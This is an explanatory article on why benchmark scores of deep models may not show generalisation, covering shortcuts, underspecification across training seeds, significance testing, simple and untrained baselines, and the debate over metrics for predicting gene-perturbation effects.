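# Benchmark accuracy and generalisation in deep models: how to test the claim and check what a model has learned against domain knowledge

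## What a benchmark score says, and why equal scores can hide different solutions

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A deep model is one such program, a neural network that passes an input, such as an image or a DNA sequence, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Researchers compare deep models largely by using benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of test items with known answers. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on such a set, whether a percentage of right answers, a correlation or another measure. When a new model beats the older ones, its developers often conclude that it has learned something about the subject itself that will hold on new data. But the score alone is not enough to establish generalisation, which means good performance on new cases.

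Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA needed a way to tell whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress. DARPA set narrow tasks with public data and scored teams on examples they had not seen. A modern benchmark consists of a prediction problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a measure of error, and a public ranking. The sciences have since adopted the method. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein-structure models that had succeeded on a benchmark, the long-running CASP contest, and medicine, meteorology and materials science now have benchmarks too.

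### What a held-out test measures

A network's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they usually start out random. A training algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Between input and answer, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers, each called a representation, or embedding, of the input. Nobody specifies what these numbers should stand for; they result from adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

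A large network can memorise its training examples, so developers keep some examples out of training and score the model on those. This is the held-out test. Write *f* for the model, (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) for the *n* held-out items with their answers, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. The measured error is the average penalty:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A benchmark score estimates the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average penalty over an unlimited supply of new items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate. The held-out items must be independent of the model, which rules out using them in training. They must be independent random draws from a single distribution, which in practice means one source with a stable mix of cases. And there must be enough of them for the average to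 stabilise.

The fresh items in that definition come from the same source as the held-out ones, so the score estimates accuracy for that source only. Suppose a team collects 10,000 scans at one hospital and sets aside a random 2,000 for testing. The score on those 2,000 estimates how well the model will do on new scans from that hospital, with the same machines, patients and labelling habits. Any quirk of the hospital is present in both parts of the data, so a model that exploits it loses no accuracy on the test.

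### A shortcut in numbers

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. The new data may come from another hospital, or involve a new drug or an unfamiliar family of proteins. Some shifts do little harm. Shifts do the most harm when the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the benchmark but not in the wider setting the claim covers.

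An invented example shows how large the damage can be. A model must say whether a scan shows a disease, and half the scans do. A real sign of the disease gives the right answer for 75% of scans at every hospital. The scanner also leaves a mark on each scan. In the benchmark, this mark agrees with the label for 90% of scans, perhaps because the hospital sends its sicker patients to one machine. At a new hospital that does the opposite, the mark agrees with the label for 10% of scans.

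| What the model follows | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The real sign | 75% | 75% |
| The scanner mark | 90% | 10% |

A model that switches from the sign to the mark gains 15 points on the benchmark, but its accuracy at the new hospital falls from 75% to 10%. Random guessing would score 50% there. The drop in accuracy doesn't show up in the held-out test because the held-out scans also carry the mark.

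If the sign and the mark err independently of each other, combining them is no more accurate on the benchmark than following the mark alone. The mark is right and the sign wrong for 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of scans, while the sign is right and the mark wrong for 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. When the two cues disagree, the mark is therefore right three times as often as the sign, so the most accurate rule available is to follow the mark every time. A training procedure that fully maximises benchmark accuracy will produce a model that ignores the medical sign.

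There is also no obvious part of the network to remove after training to get rid of a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that shortcut learning was spread across all the layers. Early layers mostly encoded the false cue, while late layers mostly lost the genuine one.

### Restating "the model generalises" as a testable claim

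*AI without representation is just inequity at scale* argues that whether a medical or other system generalises depends on where developers built it, where people use it and what task it is meant to support. A claim that a model generalises can be tested only if it specifies all three.

To make the claim testable, the team has to specify the new cases, the measure and the passing threshold. For the invented model, the claim might read: "At each of five hospitals that supplied no training data, the model labels at least 70% of scans correctly." A model that follows the real sign should pass, and one that follows the mark will fail at any hospital where the mark no longer goes with the correct label. The words "at each" matter because an average over five hospitals could hide very low accuracy at one of them. The threshold should come from the intended use, for instance the accuracy of current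 practice, and the team should set it before seeing the results. In drug discovery, the new cases might be compounds unlike any in the training set, and the measure might be the correlation between predicted and measured potency.

Psychologists have long faced the same gap between a test score and what people want to conclude from it, and they study it under the name validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this theory to benchmarks. In their scheme, written *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, a measurement implies an inference only together with certain assumptions. They distinguish five inferences.

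| Inference | What it concludes | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will score the same on fresh items from the benchmark's own source | Items independent of the model, random draws from one distribution, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will score the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data sources; scores on one metric are informative about others |
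| Conceptualisation | It will score the same on the task as such, for example "image classification" | The problem captures the task, the data represent its classes, the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | The best score of many models marks the limit of what can be predicted | Varied models, enough data, and measurements of the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the model's scores for a given purpose | The decision rule reflects real usefulness, is fair across subgroups and has no bad systemic effects |

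In this table, "generalisation" covers only new items from the same source, but people who say that a diagnostic model generalises usually mean at least the extrapolation step, and often the decision too.

The procedure is to state the inference, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes on which the best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The inference they test is that image classification in general improved by that much. When other researchers built a new test set using the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, though their order stayed the same. Roughly a fifth of the images also have more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about absolute error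 and keep the one about how models rank. A ranking can change in a new setting too, as in the scanner example, where it reverses at the new hospital.

The conceptualisation step can be weak across a whole field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks labelled with capabilities such as knowledge or reasoning. Model rankings correlated as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. A gain on a "reasoning" benchmark therefore may not be evidence about reasoning in particular.

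### Underspecification

The scanner mark was favoured over the real sign because it scored higher on the benchmark. If the mark instead agreed with the label for 75% of the benchmark scans, a model that follows the sign and a model that follows the mark would tie, and no held-out test from that source, however large, could separate their scores. Chance would determine which of the two training produces. At the new hospital, the model that follows the sign would still score 75% and the one that follows the mark 10%.

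Underspecification means that many different learned solutions score equally well on the same held-out test. Statisticians have known a related idea, the Rashomon effect, since 2001, but the modern account comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The paper distinguishes underspecification from the more familiar failure in which the training data favour a bad cue, as when a skin-cancer classifier learns to look for the ink that doctors draw round suspicious lesions. Every retrained model should show the same defect in that case, whereas retrained models differ from one another when the problem is underspecification.

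That difference is the basis for an experiment in which researchers train the same model many times, changing only something trivial, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They confirm that the copies have matching scores on held-out data, then give them stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to check a stated expectation. A stress test may score subgroups separately, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter a single input and compare the outputs. If the copies' results diverge, the training data and procedure did not determine the behaviour under test.

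The simplest example in the paper uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and early data can determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.1 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20 both give growth of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. Over the whole epidemic, however, the model predicts a peak of about 0.4% of the population infected at once with the first pair of values and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the arbitrary starting guess for *D* determined which forecast the model produced. Outside knowledge of how long patients remain infectious would help settle which forecast is right, while more early data of the same kind would hardly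 help.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on some 300 million images. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) |
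|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. The correlations between a copy's standard score and its scores on corrupted images were indistinguishable from zero. Any two ResNet copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. The table also shows that the effect depends on the type of shift, since changes in brightness barely separated the copies. The larger model was far more accurate under every corruption, but it still had this problem.

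In medicine the results were mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain the excess in all but one of the four types tested, and the authors call that analysis exploratory. Their genetic example is clearer. They built 1,000 simple predictors of eye pressure, each using different stand-ins for groups of closely correlated genetic variants. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, but they varied far more on "non-British" participants, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

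Later work has found the same pattern in models that scientists use or hope to use. In *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of Basenji2, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA. The copies' predictions agreed closely on held-out stretches of the reference human genome. The researchers then used the copies to predict whether genetic variants already linked to gene expression raise or lower it. For 55% of the variants, the five copies did not all predict the same direction. Even when all five predictions agreed, they were correct only about 65% of the time.

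Two studies from October 2026 measured how much results vary between training seeds at new clinical sites. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a model to grade eye disease with four different seeds and measured its agreement with reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.882 (standard deviation 0.009) on held-out images from the source dataset, but 0.410 (standard deviation 0.057, range 0.327 to 0.455) on another dataset. Distribution shift explains the large drop common to all four copies, and underspecification explains the sixfold growth in spread. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, found that models predicting death in intensive care varied about eight times more between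 seeds at a Swiss hospital than at the American hospital that supplied the training data.

Seeds do not always matter this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical phrases and found mostly stable results across three seeds. The larger disagreements tended to occur on constructions the models had learned poorly. However, three seeds are few, and the tests did not examine other shifts. Where seeds do matter, they also make it harder to compare methods on the benchmark itself. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulated medical-imaging studies and found that if scores vary by one point from seed to seed, a one-point lead of one method over another is very likely to be spurious, whatever the size of the test set.

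Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy cannot determine which of many trained copies of a model is best. If birds always appear against foliage in a dataset, a model that recognises birds and a model that recognises foliage fit the data equally well, and more photographs of birds in foliage will not tell them apart. The information that the label refers to the animal has to come from a person who knows the task, or from data in which birds appear elsewhere, such as on streets.

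### Similar accuracy from different features

The copies above gave different answers, which made their differences visible. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points to a case that is harder to notice, in which equally accurate models reach the same answer from different evidence. A model's architecture, the plan of its layers, can cause this because each architecture has an inductive bias, a tendency towards one kind of rule when the data allow several.

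In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in images of gastruloids, colonies of human stem cells that imitate aspects of the early embryo. They grew 1,058 colonies, treated half with a drug that produces abnormal chromosome numbers, and photographed them all every six hours for two days, producing 9,252 images. A second dataset contained 15,000 images from 1,000 simulated tumours, half of which grew among healthy cells.

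The comparison covered four architectures of nearly equal size, with between 2.74 and 2.79 million trainable parameters. A convolutional network slides small windows over the image and builds up from local patterns. A Fourier neural operator breaks the image into waves of different frequencies and processes those, so each step uses the whole image and favours broad, smooth structure. A vision transformer relates patches of the image to one another. A multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the four, has no built-in spatial structure. Each network compressed an image into 16 numbers, which two further networks used to reconstruct the image and predict when in the sequence it was taken. Training at this stage did not involve chromosomes and minimised a weighted error, with a weight of 0.9 for the image and 0.1 for the time.

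The team then trained a separate classifier on the sequence of compressed images to tell normal colonies from abnormal ones, or to tell the two kinds of tumour apart. They kept all images of a colony together, in either the training set or the test set. They ran everything four times, with new starting weights and a new split each time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.50.

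| Architecture | Colonies: balanced accuracy (± standard deviation) | Simulated tumours: balanced accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 0.69 ± 0.13 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
| Convolutional network | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| Vision transformer | 0.53 ± 0.20 | 0.51 ± 0.11 |

To find out what produced the two best scores, Evarts and colleagues mapped the parts of each image that most affected its reconstruction. The convolutional network's maps had many small spots, while the Fourier operator's were broad and continuous. The team also took the directions in the 16-number representation that mattered most to the classifier, moved a colony three standard deviations along each one, and rebuilt the image. For the convolutional network, the changes were mostly intricate, intermixed patterns. For the Fourier operator,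 they tended to be arranged around the colony's centre. A biologist guided by the first model would look for the cause of the abnormality in how cells cluster locally, while one guided by the second would look at the shape of the whole colony.

The evidence for this contrast is only suggestive. It rests on visual inspection, and the patterns were less distinct under other training settings. The Fourier operator's maps also sometimes highlighted the upper-left corner of the image, which may be a technical artefact. The scores are modest, and with four runs and such wide spreads, "similar accuracy" partly means that the experiment could not distinguish the architectures. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect from the arithmetic of the two designs.

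The study also found that reconstruction quality was a poor guide to biological usefulness in the colony and tumour images. Developers often judge a compressed representation by how well the original can be rebuilt from it, assuming that a faithful copy must have kept what matters. The multilayer perceptron and the vision transformer rebuilt the images with low error but were the worst at telling the classes apart. The Fourier operator had the best average classification score, but a laboratory choosing by reconstruction error would have rejected it because its error was slightly the highest on both datasets. Across all the models, neither the image error nor the time error correlated strongly with classification performance. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) disputes the broader assumption that better performance implies a better underlying representation, and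 proposes that a network may hold a single concept in several disconnected pieces.

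## Measuring the gain against chance and against simple methods

A claim that a new model has learned more than the old ones usually rests on a difference between two scores. That difference may be noise, or it may be real but small compared with the score that a method with no knowledge of the subject gets on the same test. Both possibilities are easy to check, using only the models' answers on the existing test items and a few simple methods for comparison.

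### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose an old model scores 90% on 1,000 test items and a new one scores 91%. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help us decide which is better.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

If the models were equally accurate, each of the 110 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √110, or about 10.5. The observed difference is 10, which gives

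$$z = \frac{60 - 50}{\sqrt{60 + 50}} = 0.95$$

This is McNemar's test. Chance produces a z beyond ±2 about one time in twenty and a z beyond ±0.95 about one time in three, so the extra point is no evidence of a gain. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three. With the same proportions on 10,000 items, only the new model would be right on 600 items and only the old model on 500, so z would be 100/√1,100 = 3.0. Chance would produce a value that extreme about three times in a thousand.

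The number of disagreements matters as well as the gap. If two models differ on only 14 of the 1,000 items, and the new one is right on 12 of them, the gain is still one point but z is 10/√14 = 2.7. A reader can't run this test from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason for developers to publish their models' answers to each item.

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. If a model tends to get all of a patient's image patches right or all of them wrong, a thousand patches from 50 patients may provide little more information than 50 independent items. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients, which means drawing 50 at random with replacement, recomputing the difference between the models, repeating this several thousand times, and counting how often the gain disappears. This also works for correlations and other scores that don't reduce to right and wrong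 answers.

### Training seeds and repeated use of a test set

McNemar's test compares two trained models, but developers usually want to claim that one method is better than another, and that claim must also account for variation between seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two methods, each averaged over *k* runs, has a standard deviation of *s*√(2/*k*). If *s* is one point, that is 1.4 points with a single run of each method and half a point with eight runs of each. Fewer runs are enough when scores vary less between seeds. The ResNet-50 models that D'Amour and colleagues trained varied by only 0.1 points on the standard ImageNet test, so a one-point lead there would be hard to attribute to the seed.

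Repeated use of one test set also produces gains that aren't real. Say a team tries 20 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and reports the best score. On 1,000 items, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores will average about 91.8%. Real variants share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. It can occur without any dishonesty, and it can build up as a field tunes its models on the same public items.

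A team can avoid inflating its own scores by choosing among variants on separate data and using the test set once. It can also register its decision rule in advance, as *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) did in evaluating three gene-expression models. Measuring how much a field's past use of a benchmark has inflated its scores requires collecting new items. The models kept their order on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which suggests that repeated use had not produced the ranking.

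### Simple baselines and a calibrated scale

A gain can be statistically significant even when little of it comes from knowledge of the subject. To check for this, researchers run a deliberately simple method, called a baseline, on the same benchmark. The simplest baselines guess at random, or always give the most common answer or the average of the training data. Another baseline is a linear model, which can only add and subtract weighted inputs. Some baselines leave out the information that ought to matter, such as those that are given only the family a protein belongs to.

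An untrained network, which has random weights, can still score above chance. Its layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so two images that match in brightness and texture tend to get nearby representations. If brightness or texture correlates with the right answer, the network will score higher. Since it has learned nothing, its score comes from the architecture and the data.

A calibrated scale shows how far a model has moved from a baseline towards the best achievable score:

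$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 15 on a benchmark where random guessing scores 5. The ceiling is 40, the score obtained by repeating the laboratory experiment and using one run to predict the other. Measured from chance, the model achieves (15 − 5)/(40 − 5) = 29% of the possible gain, and its developers could also say that it is three times better than chance. But if an untrained network of the same design scores 13, training has achieved (15 − 13)/(40 − 13) = 7% of the possible gain.

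Any error in the scores used to calculate the percentage carries over to the result. If the untrained network's score is uncertain by one point either way, the 7% could be between 4% and 11%. A ceiling from repeated experiments also depends on how noisy those experiments are, and when it lies close to the baseline, small errors in either can change the percentage a lot. A model that scores the same as an untrained network may have learned nothing, or it may have learned something the benchmark can't detect. Testing it on a second benchmark, or finding another model that beats the baseline on the first, can help to show which explanation is right.

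### Untrained networks on microscope images

Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, compared such baselines with foundation models for microscopy, which are trained once on a broad collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. The team works mainly at French universities and research institutes. The paper discloses that one member works for Valence Labs, a part of the drug-discovery company Recursion that developed three of the models in the study.

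The crudest baseline reduced each colour channel of an image to its mean brightness, standard deviation and skewness, which discards all shapes and positions. The next baselines were untrained networks, including one with a single layer of random filters. For tissue images, the researchers also built a baseline from cell positions. They used existing software to locate each cell's nucleus, joined each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours, and drew the connections as a black-and-white picture. A model given only this picture has information about how the cells are arranged but not about their shape or staining.

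One of the benchmarks, RxRx3-core, contains images of human cells in which experimenters had knocked out one of 736 genes. Fluorescent dyes mark the parts of each cell. Knocking out genes with related functions should change the cells in similar ways. Svatko and colleagues combined the representations of ten images per gene into one profile, compared all roughly 270,000 pairs of genes, and took the 5% most similar. The score, recall, is the share of gene pairs with a known relationship that falls in this top 5%. A random ordering would score 0.05.

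| Method on RxRx3-core | Average recall (± standard deviation across three subsets) |
|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 0.16 ± 0.02 |
| CellProfiler (hand-designed measurements of cells) | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Untrained vision transformer | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| OpenPhenom (foundation model trained on cell images) | 0.20 ± 0.02 |

OpenPhenom's recall is four times chance, a lead of 0.15, but the untrained network beats chance by 0.14. The 0.01 difference between them is smaller than the variation between subsets. The trained and untrained transformers also ranked the gene pairs in much the same order, so they probably relied on the same cues. Redrawing the random weights three times barely changed the results. Trained networks became more accurate from layer to layer on ordinary photographs, but on RxRx3-core the deeper layers were no better than the early ones and often worse.

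Behind the average, results differed widely between the five databases of known relationships. An untrained transformer recovered 30% to 40% of the pairs listed in hu.MAP, a catalogue of proteins that work together in complexes, but only about 4%, no better than chance, of those in SIGNOR, which records signalling relationships. This may be because losing any member of an essential complex kills or stunts many cells, which would make the images similar enough for even an untrained network to match them, but the study did not establish this.

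Two private Recursion models reached about 1.5 times the recall of the other trained and untrained models on a balanced subset of the same benchmark. This is evidence that ten images per gene can carry enough signal for a model to stand out, even though the full dataset has between about 50 and 9,450 per gene. So the benchmark can detect some kinds of learning, and it is harder to attribute OpenPhenom's tie with the untrained network to the test. Recursion trained both models on large proprietary collections of similar images. It has released their representations of the RxRx3-core images but not the models, so Svatko and colleagues could not examine their layers or test them on other datasets.

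Training helped more clearly on their JUMP-CP benchmark, where a model has to match images of cells treated with the same compound, out of eight, across seven laboratories. Random ordering scores a mean average precision of 0.125, and the single random layer scored 0.32 to 0.37. The pretrained models consistently did better than the untrained ones, but the advantage varied by compound. Some compounds had so little visible effect that every model was near chance, and others had such obvious effects that untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones. The gain came from compounds with subtle effects, including one that only the pretrained models retrieved reliably.

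A related test used 86 compounds, two for each of 43 mechanisms of action. OpenPhenom matched 37.8% of repeat treatments with the same compound, compared with 30.5% for the single random layer and 5% by chance. When the task was to match two different compounds with the same mechanism, OpenPhenom scored 11.4% and the random layer 12.8%. In this test, training improved recognition of a compound but not of its mechanism, which a drug researcher would more often want to know.

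The tissue benchmark, HEST-1k, pairs images of stained tissue with measurements of gene expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene. It tests how well a model's representation of an image patch predicts the expression of 50 genes in patients held out of training. The score is the average correlation between predicted and measured expression. The table gives results for a version in which the researchers merged neighbouring patches. Each entry except the cell count is the best result from several models.

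| Method on merged HEST-1k patches | Kidney cancer | Prostate cancer | Skin cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.12 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.27 ± 0.08 |
| Number of cells only | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| Cell positions only | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
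| Trained on tissue images | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.06 |

In kidney cancer, training on tissue images tripled the correlation, and using the number or position of cells gave much lower correlations. In colon cancer, the same kind of training improved on counting cells by only 0.08, which is about the spread between folds. The kidney result is also the best supported, because it comes from 24 patients, while the other three datasets have two patients each. Picking the best of 14 tissue models for each cancer somewhat overstates their performance, but the gain remains without that selection. Averaged over all nine datasets in the benchmark, a single tissue model, UNIv2, reached 0.47, compared with 0.28 for counting cells and 0.24 for an untrained transformer.

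The choice of baseline and image size can reverse a conclusion. When sorting breast tissue into seven classes, the tissue model H-Optimus-1 scored 48 out of 100 on image patches of 448 pixels, while a model given only cell positions scored 49. On patches of 896 pixels, H-Optimus-1 scored 76 and the best position-only model scored 53. The larger patches excluded the smallest tissue regions, so the two tests used slightly different cases.

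### The dispute over gene perturbations

A baseline's score depends on both the metric and the data, and researchers who predict the effects of gene perturbations have been arguing since 2025 about which metrics to trust. A perturbation experiment raises or lowers the activity of a chosen gene and measures how the expression of thousands of other genes responds. Laboratories can't test every gene and gene pair in every cell type, so a model that predicted the untested cases would help find drug targets. The developers of scGPT and scFoundation, two foundation models pretrained on data from millions of cells, reported that their models could make such predictions.

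Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep models with much simpler methods. All three worked in Heidelberg, at the university or the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and Ahlmann-Eltze has since moved to University College London. They began with an experiment that had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The "additive" baseline simply adds the two single effects. If *y* stands for expression after perturbing gene A, gene B or nothing (∅), its prediction is

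$$\hat{y}^{AB} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\varnothing}$$

Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum, in an analysis repeated over five random splits of the pairs.

An interaction is a pair of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their single effects. The additive baseline always predicts that sum, so it can't predict interactions. The researchers identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, then checked whether the models could find them. None of the models did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline finds some interactions because its prediction is furthest from the sum where the single effects are large, and the joint effect often falls short of the sum there. The deep models also mostly predicted joint effects that fell short of the sum. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce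 each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

Predicting the effect of a gene that no training experiment has perturbed is harder. For this task the team built a linear model that describes each measured gene and each perturbation with ten numbers:

$$Y \approx G W P^{\top} + b$$

Here *Y* holds the measured expression values, *G* the descriptions of the measured genes, *P* those of the perturbations, and *b* each gene's average over the training perturbations. *G* comes from a standard statistical summary of the training data, and the description of a perturbation is the row of *G* for the perturbed gene. The fitting step finds only the 100 entries of *W*. This amounts to assuming that genes whose expression varies together will have similar effects when perturbed. On three further datasets, no deep model consistently beat this model, or even *b* alone, which predicts the same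 values for every perturbation.

When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put the gene representations from scGPT and scFoundation into their linear model, it beat the average but did not consistently beat the version built from the training data alone. A linear model that took its perturbation descriptions from a separate perturbation experiment consistently did best. Perturbation data therefore carried over to new experiments, and for two of the three datasets to a new type of cell, whereas pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells added little.

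The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but the team took some care to be fair, for instance by asking the models' developers to review its code. Others reached similar results independently. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), all at Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simple averages did about as well as the established methods across ten datasets.

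### What the metrics measure

Miller and colleagues (October 2025) replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the fault lay mostly with the metrics. Henry Miller is head of machine learning at Shift Bioscience, a company that promotes such models for finding drug targets. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) had already set out much of the reasoning in *Diversity by Design*, written at Shift Bioscience with a co-author at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Both sides accept that an average over all perturbations can score very well even though it contains no information about the gene in question, but they draw different conclusions from this.

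One reason for the high score is that perturbed cells often differ from untreated ones in a shared way, whichever gene the experimenters chose. The popular metric Pearson delta is the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. Suppose each measured change consists of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to the perturbation, and the shared part has three times the variance. Predicting only the shared part then gives a correlation of √(3/4) = 0.87. Pearson delta also does not depend on the overall size of the predicted change, so a prediction ten times too large can still score a perfect 1.

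Plain squared error has a different weakness. If a perturbation changes 50 of 5,000 genes by one unit each, a prediction of no change has a mean squared error of 50/5,000 = 0.010. A model that gets all 50 right but is off by 0.15 on each of the others has an error of 0.022, more than twice as large, even though it predicts the changes a biologist is looking for. Even a sound method can score worse than the average if its estimates are noisy and the true effects are small. Models trained to minimise squared error are therefore prone to mode collapse, in which they make nearly the same prediction for every perturbation.

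Mejia and colleagues proposed weights *w* that favour the genes distinguishing one perturbation from all the others. A gene's weight grows with the square of a statistic that compares its expression in cells with that perturbation with its expression in cells with any other. The weighted squared error multiplies each gene's squared error by its weight. If the 50 changed genes in the example had nearly all the weight, the prediction of no change would have an error close to 1, and the model's error would be close to 0.

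Their other metric, weighted delta *R*², measures changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated one. Write Δ for the true change of a gene, Δ̂ for the predicted change, and Δ̄ for the weighted mean of the true changes:

$$R_w^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g w_g(\hat{\Delta}_g - \Delta_g)^2}{\sum_g w_g(\bar{\Delta} - \Delta_g)^2}$$

If the prediction is the average perturbed cell, Δ̂ = 0 for every gene. The numerator then equals the denominator plus Δ̄², so the score can't be above zero.

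These changes also have drawbacks. The weights come from the measured response, so the metric concentrates on genes that are known to have responded and barely penalises a model that wrongly predicts changes elsewhere. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk given the month after Miller's paper appeared, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) made a similar objection to scoring models only on the genes that respond most, and they listed a drawback for each of the main options.

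| Metric | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Distance between predicted and measured expression | Sensitive to outliers; unaffected genes can swamp the rest |
| Pearson correlation of raw expression | Whether highly expressed genes are predicted to be high | Nearly always close to 1 |
| Pearson delta from untreated cells | Direction and pattern of the change | A shared response gives the average a high score |
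| Pearson delta from the average perturbed cell | Pattern specific to this perturbation | Harder to interpret, with no obvious baseline |
| Centroid accuracy | Whether the prediction is closer to the right perturbation's result than to those of others | Depends on how similar the perturbations are |
| Recall of interactions | Share of non-additive effects found | Applies only to double perturbations |

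Miller and colleagues examined 13 metrics on 14 datasets. They rated each metric by how well it separated uninformative predictions from a positive control, which represents the best result the data allow. In the earlier paper, the positive control used half of the cells with a given perturbation to predict the other half. Plain squared error and Pearson delta often did badly, while weighted and rank-based metrics did consistently better. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, untreated-cell and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline for pairs of perturbations.

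This is a fair answer to the claim that deep models learn nothing specific about a perturbation, but a weaker answer to the Heidelberg results as a whole. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored the gene pairs on the genes that responded most, with the same outcome, and the failure to find interactions did not depend on Pearson delta. For pairs, the strongest baseline is the sum of two measured effects, which is informative and specific to the genes involved.

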